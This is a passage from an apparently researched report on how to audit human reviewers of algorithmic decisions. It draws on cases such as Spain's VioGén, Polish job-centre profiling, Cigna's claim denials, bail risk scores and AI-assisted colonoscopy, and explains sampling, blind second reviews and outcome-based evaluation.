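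The acceptance rate alone cannot establish whether officers are deferring to the system, though Eticas, which audits algorithms, concludes that they are. Officers can raise the score but not lower it, so an officer who thought it was too high is recorded as agreeing with it. Officers also influence the score beforehand by filling in the form. And if the software gave the right score 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would accept 95% of its scores.

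A change in acceptance when officers are busy would reveal more about how carefully they review. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the automatic score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload does not make the scores more accurate, so they seem to have reviewed cases less carefully, although the cases may also have changed.

The Star also describes a New York Times analysis of a judicial review of 98 homicides. VioGén had rated 55 of the women killed, or 56%, as being at negligible or low risk. About 87% of active cases in 2021 had one of those two ratings, so the women who were killed had tended to have higher ratings than other women in the system. To find out whether human review failed them, an auditor would need to know what each officer saw and whether it justified a higher rating.

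### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. It put about a third of them in the profile that offered almost no help. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's later paper, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025), puts the rate below 4%.

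AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Nearly half of counsellors had overridden the software at least once, so many of them knew how to do so.

Lack of time is part of the explanation. In December 2014 the average interview, based on a 24-question form, lasted 5.2 minutes, and each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 people. The record-keeping also discouraged overrides. Counsellors had to write a justification for changing a profile but not for accepting one, and the software warned them that it registered every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

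*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that some influenced the result through the data they entered. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. If the computer then produced the profile the counsellor wanted, the log would show an ordinary acceptance. To find such decisions, an auditor needs the answers as the jobseeker gave them and any edits made before the final result.

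The Polish system also shows why a log should record the software version. The ministry had tuned the formula to split people among the profiles 20–60–20, and later quietly changed the target to 15–70–15. It expected the change to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Someone who compared override rates before and after without knowing about the change could easily have attributed any difference to the counsellors.

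*How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same system, groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An auditor who finds a very low override rate should probably check all four before concluding that the reviewers are careless.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. The software compares each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not cover. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

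At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never opened the patient files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds, so the average doesn't mean that doctors looked at each claim for a second. A log that records only the average time per decision would hide this, so it should also record batch approvals and which documents the reviewer opened.

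Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes and said it was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. According to the company, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, is used only after treatment and pays the vast majority of claims automatically. Denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

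These points affect how much harm the process could do, but the statement includes no other figure for review time. A doctor's review is still useful when the software is simple. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover a patient's $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

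Courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed. Courthouse News reports that the surviving claims concern breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, and that the judge cited Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). In its formal answer in May 2025, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which the parties filed in August, gives a trial date of 30 November 2027.

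A very short review time is good evidence that no review took place, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. An organisation can set a sensible minimum review time by timing a few experts on the same material.

Appeals also reveal errors, but only some of them. Cigna expected just 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica reported that a US lawmaker later cited figures, apparently from outside Cigna's commercial plans, in which about 80% of a group of denials were reversed. If both percentages applied to appeals against the 300,000 denials, patients would appeal 15,000 and Cigna would reverse 12,000 of those. Nobody would look again at the other 285,000. The 80% rate would not apply to them, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

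### Why the override rate misleads

Even a complete log can mislead managers who look mainly at how often reviewers override the AI. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, and its reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the correct outputs, which makes 490 false alarms. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors adds 160 justified overrides, for a total of 650. A weaker reviewer who catches 40% adds 80, for a total of 570.

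| | AI errors | Overrides | Errors missed | Errors expected among 500 approved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 200 | 650 (6.5%) | 40 | 2 |
| Weaker reviewer | 200 | 570 (5.7%) | 120 | 6 |
| Careful reviewer, better AI | 100 | 575 (5.8%) | 20 | 1 |

The weaker reviewer misses three times as many errors as the stronger one, but has an override rate less than one percentage point lower. The rates are close because most overrides are false alarms, and both reviewers raise the same number of those.

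The last row of the table may be an even bigger problem for managers. If a new version of the AI makes half as many errors, the careful reviewer's override rate falls by almost exactly as much as if a weaker reviewer had taken over. A manager who sees the rate drop from 6.5% to 5.7% cannot tell which happened. Checking the overrides would not help, because about 14% are justified in both cases.

Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse. The weaker reviewer could reach an 8.6% override rate by wrongly rejecting 8% of correct outputs instead of 5%, without catching any more errors. The same caution applies to high approval rates, such as those for permission prompts in Claude Code.

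### A blind second look

To find the errors a reviewer missed, the organisation draws a random sample of approved cases and has a second person decide each one again without knowing what the first reviewer decided. In the example, 500 approvals should contain about two errors if the reviewer is careful, six if the reviewer is weaker, and one if the AI has improved.

The second reviewer should not know the first reviewer's decision, because people copy each other. Second readers in English breast screening did this when they could see a colleague's decision. If the second reviewer receives only approved cases, they can work out the decision even when it and the first reviewer's name have been removed, so the organisation should mix in some rejected cases.

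Ideally, the second person would also work without the AI's answer, since seeing it could keep them from noticing what it leaves out. This is practical for a scan or a short claim, but would take too long for a 40-page report. In that case, the second person can at least receive the source documents and a list of points to verify.

### How many cases to check

Chance can make two and six hard to tell apart. Suppose that a manager investigates any reviewer whose sample contains at least a certain number of errors, and that the second look is always right. The table uses the error rates from the example.

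| Approvals checked | Errors that trigger an investigation | Chance of investigating the careful reviewer | Chance of clearing the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 or more | 7% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 8 or more | 7% | 6% |
| 1,500 | 12 or more | 3% | 3% |

A sample of 500 would therefore clear the weaker reviewer almost a quarter of the time. Checking 1,000 cases is much more reliable but takes about 83 hours at five minutes each, which is a lot for one reviewer. An organisation with ten reviewers could check 100 cases from each and get a fairly good estimate for the team, but would learn little about any individual.

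If the AI rarely made errors, the sample would have to be even larger. With 20 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 200, even the weaker reviewer would miss only 12, and a sample of 500 would most likely contain none of them. Planting errors is then probably an easier way to measure what reviewers catch, with a small random sample to look for unexpected problems.

### Sampling by risk

An organisation can find more errors by checking the approvals most likely to contain them, such as those that took a few seconds or in which the AI had low confidence. Suppose a tenth of the weaker reviewer's approvals have these warning signs, and that this tenth contains half of the 120 missed errors. Checking 250 approvals with these signs and 250 without them would find about 18 errors, compared with six in a random sample of 500.

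That is a big advantage if the aim is to correct mistakes. But the estimate of how many errors the reviewer missed in total would be no more precise, with a standard error of about 46 in both designs, because the estimate for the unmarked cases would depend on only about two errors. The organisation also has to weight the results, counting each marked case about four times and each unmarked one about 34 times. Otherwise it would conclude that 3.5% of approvals were wrong, when the true figure is 1.3%.

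The AI's own score should never be the only guide to which cases get a second look. VioGén schedules the next assessment within 72 hours for extreme-risk cases but only after 60 days for low-risk cases, unless there is a new incident. This is a reasonable use of limited police time, but a woman whom the system wrongly rates as low-risk may wait weeks before anyone is due to reconsider the rating. Randomly checking some low-risk cases in the first few days would find such mistakes sooner.

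### When the auditors disagree

So far the example has assumed that the second look is always right. If the auditor is only as good as the careful reviewer, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor would wrongly object to about 25 correct outputs among 500 approvals. With the real errors the auditor catches, the total would be about 27 objections for the careful reviewer and 30 for the weaker one, so a raw count of disagreements would be almost useless for telling the two apart.

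Someone therefore has to settle each disagreement, preferably a third person or a small panel that doesn't know who said what. With about 30 cases to settle, this adds little work. Settling disagreements won't find the errors that both the reviewer and the auditor missed. There may be many of these, because the errors left among approved cases have already got past one person. Adding some cases with known answers to the auditor's pile would give a rough estimate of how many errors the audit misses.

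Radiologists have long done this kind of checking. In RADPEER, a programme run by the American College of Radiology, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at an earlier one and scores how far they agree with the colleague who reported on it. This adds little work, because the radiologist would usually compare the two scans anyway. But seeing the colleague's report may influence the score, and so may the new scan, which can show how the disease developed. Participants typically record serious disagreements in a small percentage of cases.

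Blind rereading produces far more disagreement. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation* (2010), Abujudeh and colleagues asked three experienced radiologists to reinterpret scans without seeing the original reports. The radiologists had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. If experts contradict themselves this often, a disagreement is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove the first reader wrong.

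The study was small and used complicated scans, so other work may produce fewer disagreements. An organisation can check how often its own auditors disagree by giving some cases to two of them independently. If they often disagree, it may need clearer rules about what counts as an error before it can judge its reviewers. It should also report unresolved cases separately, since counting them all as errors or all as correct could change the result more than any difference between reviewers.

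Many radiology departments have moved from scoring colleagues to "peer learning", in which radiologists discuss instructive mistakes without grading one another. This probably makes people more willing to report errors. But a set of instructive mistakes can't show how often mistakes happen, so a department that wants to know its miss rate still needs a random sample of cases.

### Comparing reviewers, hours and versions

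A manager who compares reviewers needs to know that they handle similar cases. If the most experienced person gets the hardest claims, that person may miss the most errors and still be the best reviewer. Assigning cases at random largely solves this. Where that isn't possible, the manager can compare reviewers within each type of case, although this makes each sample smaller.

Chance also matters more when an organisation compares many reviewers. Suppose 20 reviewers are all as good as the careful one in the example. If the organisation checks 500 approvals from each and flags anyone with five or more errors, it will probably flag at least one of them. Checking a second sample from anyone flagged is a fairer next step than a warning.

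Comparing decision records by hour can reveal fatigue or an excessive workload. Reviewers might, for instance, miss twice as many errors in the last hour of a shift. But people often leave difficult cases until the end of the day, so the software should put cases in random order before anyone attributes the difference to fatigue.

The clearest way to compare a new version of the AI with the old one is to run both for a few weeks and assign each case to one of them at random. The same reviewers then see both versions' work under the same conditions. If the organisation switches every case to the new version at once, any change in missed errors might instead come from a new manager, a busier season or different customers.

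### Monitoring the reviewers

Companies can use records of review times to detect hurried review, but also to press reviewers to work faster. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The company's dashboards gave handling times for other work, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they could not do a good job in that time, according to an investigation republished by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation.

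Managers should therefore use time records mainly to check whether reviewers have enough time. If half of a team spends less than the minimum on each case, the cause is probably the workload. If managers rank reviewers by speed or override rate, reviewers will approve faster or override more often without necessarily catching more errors.

The Polish system suggests a further precaution. An employer could ask reviewers for a short reason in a random selection of cases, whatever they decide, instead of only when they override the AI. The employer would collect less information about overrides, but reviewers would have less reason to avoid overriding the AI.

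Staff also have an interest in privacy. Auditors need to know which documents a reviewer opened and roughly how long the review took, but they rarely need screen recordings or a log of every keystroke. The employer can replace names with codes, let reviewers see and correct their own records, and delete the detailed records after the audit. The people in the files need protection too, because a second look at a VioGén case, for example, would show another officer intimate details about a woman who had reported violence.

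None of this has to prevent outside scrutiny. Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, free of charge and in confidence, but that audit never took place, so Eticas had to rely on interviews and public court data about homicides. Spain's interior ministry was no more open about VeriPol, a tool for detecting false police reports that it stopped using in October 2024. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that the ministry refused to tell journalists how many cases the tool had processed each year or what share it had classed as false. Neither figure would have identified an officer or anyone who had filed a report.

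## Comparing reviewed decisions with later outcomes

A second review of a decision shows whether another expert agrees with it. Later events, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a defendant returned to court, can show whether the decision was right. That makes outcomes the strongest test of human review, but also the hardest evidence to use, because a decision often determines which outcomes can be observed.

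### Selective labels

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for some decisions. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, each with an algorithm's recommendation, and releases 800. The algorithm also recommended releasing 800, but not all the same people.

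| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, algorithm would release | 700 | 90 |
| Judge released, algorithm would detain | 100 | 30 |
| Judge detained, algorithm would release | 100 | unknown |
| Judge detained, algorithm would detain | 100 | unknown |

The judge's decisions led to 120 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's would have led to 90, plus any by the 100 people in the third row. The algorithm would have done better than the judge if fewer than 30 of those people had committed misconduct, and worse if more than 30 had. The logs can't be used to find out how many would have, because those people were in jail.

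If an auditor assumes first the best and then the worst about the cases with unknown outcomes, the algorithm's total ranges from 90 to 190. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied both extremes to real bail decisions and found that the share of judges who did worse than an algorithm could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

The audit is supposed to test whether the judge noticed anything useful beyond the risk score. Assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score presupposes that the judge noticed nothing more.

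### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated what would have happened to jailed defendants in a large mid-Atlantic US city if they had been released. Bail judges there worked in shifts, and defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges released more people than others, and the researchers used these differences to make their estimates.

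Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for an algorithm that releases everyone with a low score. Repeating the calculation for different score limits estimates the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.

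The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This matters because a judge who overrides the algorithm may think it is wrong about a defendant, or may simply accept more risk to keep fewer people in jail. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those they released in line with it, but that difference alone doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes.

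The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

On average, these overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same number of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

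The estimates depend on extending a line to a release rate that few judges reach, although most were already close to it at most score limits. Other ways of extending it gave similar results, as did other definitions of misconduct. A more important limit is that these judges had little chance to get information the algorithm didn't have. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers with more time and better information might add more.

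### Which reviewers add information

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so an auditor could not have distinguished them by override rate. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so the extra information they considered was helping them. For the worse judges, who did worse than their imitations, it was mostly adding noise. Other organisations could use the same test wherever they have enough data on outcomes.

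The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, without any detectable benefit. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement but had about as much experience on the bench. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence on how judges use extra information suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

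The study can show that most judges did worse than the algorithm, but it can't reliably identify which ones. The average judge handled about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With misconduct at around 16%, chance could move that judge's rate by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. A court that used these rates to decide which judges should lose the power to override would therefore make many mistakes. Teaching all judges which factors predict misconduct is safer.

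Outcome studies in other fields also suggest that overrides often do harm. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires. In another study they cite, most departures by doctors from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. But a third found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

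### Randomly showing or hiding the AI's advice

An organisation can also show the AI's advice in a random half of cases and hide it in the rest. This measures whether the advice improves people's decisions, and it works even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with a risk score and 1,000 without:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 590 |
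| Released, misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Because assignment was random, each group had about the same number of people who would have behaved well if released. Judges who saw the score released 30 more of these people, so they wrongly detained about 30 fewer. They also released 10 fewer people who went on to commit misconduct. Showing judges the score therefore prevented about 40 mistakes, although the total number of mistakes is unknown.

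The calculation requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave. It also requires many cases. In this example the margin of error is about 63 mistakes either way, so the apparent benefit could easily be due to chance. The trial would need about 5,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement this large.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used this method in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between cash bail and release without a deposit in 1,891 first-arrest cases. In a random half of the cases, they received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that many American courts use. Judges disagreed with its recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it and about 25% when they did.

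Seeing the score did not significantly reduce the share of wrong decisions, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. There was also no clear evidence that judges became better at choosing when to override the score. These were interim results, and with about 950 cases in each group, the trial could have missed an improvement as large as the one in the example.

Nobody in the trial followed the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for how well that would have worked. The limits were still informative because outcomes were missing only for the 7–9% of cases in which the score recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020),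 an earlier analysis of the same trial, also suggested that the recommendations were harsher than necessary.

The Wisconsin result is compatible with the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm told risky defendants from safe ones. The Wisconsin comparison also depended on how strict each side was, so an algorithm that ranked defendants well could still do worse by recommending cash bail too often. The score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who did not see the score imposed cash bail in 25%.

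The result also depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. Only about 5% of the Wisconsin cases led to a new violent crime, so if unnecessary bail and a violent crime count equally, the more lenient side will usually score better. Many people would give the crime more weight, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can include that extra weight.

### When advice changes the reviewer's incentives

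A recommendation can change decisions without improving anyone's estimate of the risk. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

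If that is right, more agreement with an AI after its introduction is poor evidence that reviewers have learned from it. Judges may already have wanted to release these defendants and can now point to the algorithm's advice if they are blamed. By the same reasoning, releasing someone against that advice becomes riskier for the judge, even when it is the right decision.

### Reconstructing what the reviewer saw

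In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial of the same score in four Utah counties. Showing judges the score raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%. But the judges were still much stricter than the score's recommendations, and imposed cash bail against them in 46% of all cases even when they could see the score. In Wisconsin, when judges and the score disagreed, the score's recommendation was usually the stricter one, so findings about overrides in one court may not apply to another, even with the same software.

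Outcomes alone cannot show whether Utah's judges were right to be strict. Among defendants whose score recommended release but whose judges did not see it, 14.0% of those given cash bail were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years, compared with 9.8% of the others. Perhaps the judges recognised people who were more dangerous than their scores indicated. Cash bail might also have made some people's lives less stable and led to more crime.

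Utah's judges made these decisions from files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officers' written accounts, and used a language model to turn the text into data. They then compared defendants who had looked alike to the judge but received different decisions, using the outcomes of those who were released to help estimate what would have happened to those who were not. The method fails if something outside the file influenced the judge. An organisation could try the same approach if its log preserves each case as the reviewer saw it.

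Imai and colleagues also argue that conventional risk scores are too narrow because they estimate only how likely a defendant is to offend if released, not how cash bail would change that likelihood. Bail may prevent one defendant's next crime, make no difference to another defendant, and make a third more likely to offend. A judge who overrides the score and releases a high-risk defendant because bail would do no good may therefore be making a sensible decision, even if the defendant is later arrested.

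### A fault in a child-welfare score

A software fault once gave child-protection workers wrong scores about real families, which experimenters could not ethically do. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool in August 2016 to help workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gave each call a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the county was to remove a child from home or receive another call. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker who didn't want to investigate one needed a supervisor's approval.

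The county later found that the tool had read some of its data incorrectly, often recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls in which the worker had a choice.

Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls that should have had the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers also resisted some of the tool's errors. They investigated 57% of the calls that displayed the label only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all calls that displayed it.

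Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later outcomes supported these decisions, as social workers who investigated opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but only 15% of the others in that range. Without those outcomes, the study would have shown only that workers agreed with the corrected score.

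The result is encouraging, but it does not show that people can generally catch an AI's errors. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones, and workers still investigated more than half of the calls that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. The workers had listened to the call and could look up the correct family history in the county's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so new staff might do worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered.

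The study also has the selective labels problem. Social workers visited only the families that call workers chose to investigate, so nobody knows how many of the other families needed help.

Organisations could learn more from faults in their systems if they kept the wrong outputs after fixing the faults. For example, a bug that misread dates for three weeks leaves a set of errors that nobody planted and reviewers did not expect. Allegheny County deserves credit for letting researchers examine its mistake.

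### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Outcomes can also reveal changes in reviewers' abilities. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A missed adenoma usually leaves no record, so hospitals track the detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. If the patients stay similar, a falling detection rate means doctors are missing more adenomas.

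*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

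The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and attentive without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. Osmani also doubted that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

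The increase in examinations may matter more because it changed which patients were examined than because it tired the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Total workload may therefore have risen much less than the figures suggest, but the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

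The results with AI also suggest that the patients may have changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the patients had stayed the same, one would expect AI to raise detection above the old level, as it has in many trials. The data also fit Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that AI had weakened the doctors' skills and then made up for only part of the loss.

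The fall was largest at the centre with the highest initial rate, which may have been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination did not change, but the total was too small to rule out a moderate decline.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter of the same title to the journal, argue that doctors may instead have shifted their attention to tasks the AI doesn't do, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They want hospitals to track performance with and without the AI separately, to make sure that doctors can still cope when it fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

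### Later colonoscopy studies

Two other studies found no decline in detection without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

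| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

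The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers measured them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may therefore be temporary. The studies also counted different things. If AI mainly makes doctors less careful about tiny polyps, a measure that leaves out polyps under 5 mm would not detect the effect.

Kudo, Ide and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that used AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023 (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Among 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who already found many adenomas maintained their performance, and those who found fewer showed no significant change. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, so this study could also have missed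 a modest loss.

Together, the three studies give weak evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill. But the Polish result is another reason to measure unaided performance before introducing AI. A hospital that only compared days with and without AI would have concluded that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, and would have missed that unaided detection was higher before AI was introduced. To better test the cause, Gan and Gan propose tracking how much unaided practice each person gets and repeatedly testing their detection.

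### Auditing overrides in other work

Some organisations can obtain the missing outcomes directly. A lender, for example, sees repayments only on loans it grants. Suppose its reviewers reject 2,000 applicants whom the AI would have accepted, and the lender breaks even if 10% of such borrowers default. It could lend to 200 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random. If 30 default, the rate is 15%, with a margin of error of about five points, so the reviewers were probably right to reject this group. If only 10 default, the reviewers are turning away good customers.

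This costs little compared with rejecting good customers for years, but it is acceptable only when the harm from mistakes is tolerable. A court can't release dangerous people as an experiment, but it can assign cases to judges at random and hide the score in some of those cases, provided the score hasn't already been shown to be useful.

These audits can also show whom overrides help or harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Albright's earlier study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced a risk score. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, any differences in how readily workers followed high scores did not add to racial disparities.

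Such comparisons quickly run short of cases. Non-white women made up 8% of the Wisconsin trial, or about 150 people. Without statistical adjustment, the estimated effect of the score on mistakes in their cases would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. An organisation that wants a more precise estimate for a small group has to collect data for longer or combine results from several sites.

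### Delays and disputed outcomes

The Utah trial counted new offences over two years, and breast-screening trials take about as long to count the cancers that appear between screenings. By then an organisation may have replaced both the AI and many of its reviewers. Outcome audits are therefore better for learning what kind of review works than for detecting a recent breakdown in review, which planted errors and second looks reveal much faster.

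The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters. An arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime, and the number of arrests depends partly on where police patrol. A person may miss a court date because a bus was late. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several definitions of misconduct, but all of them relied on official records and could share the same distortions.

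A successful intervention can look like a mistake. If a social worker visits a struggling family early enough, the visit may prevent a crisis, and an auditor who sees only that no child was harmed might conclude that the visit was unnecessary. Comparing similar families with and without visits would avoid this error.

### Values that outcomes leave out

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were legally allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was reasonable to evaluate their overrides by that outcome. A sentencing judge, by contrast, might give a young defendant a shorter sentence because young people are less to blame for their actions, despite expecting a higher risk of reoffending. An audit based on reoffending would count that decision as an error.

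Judges may weigh several aims when sentencing, while the algorithm often predicts outcomes relevant to only some of them. Angelova and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's research as an example of this difficulty. *Man and machine* reports that Stevenson and Doleac, like other researchers, found that judges often override algorithmic recommendations. Frequent overrides don't show whether the judges predicted badly or disagreed with the score's priorities. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that risk scores have generally reduced incarceration less than their supporters hoped, largely because judges differ so much in whether they follow the scores.

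*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that people may consider a human decision more legitimate, or value justice that responds to the individual, even if a rule would predict better. This is a serious reason to keep a judge, but it does not justify overrides that make both prediction and fairness worse. The paper also cites research in which simple decision trees using a few cues accurately reproduced British judges' bail decisions, so human decisions can be less individual than they appear.

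An organisation can manage the problem better by deciding in advance which aims justify an override and asking reviewers to record which one applied. If a reviewer writes that an applicant is a better risk than the AI predicted, the organisation can test that claim against repayment data, but if the reason is mercy, someone has to judge whether the organisation wants its reviewers to be merciful, and at what cost.

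## Accident investigations of failed human supervision

Outcome studies need many decisions to show how well human review works, but accident investigators can learn a lot from a single failure by reconstructing what the machine did, what the person saw and what the organisation had decided beforehand.

### The Uber test car

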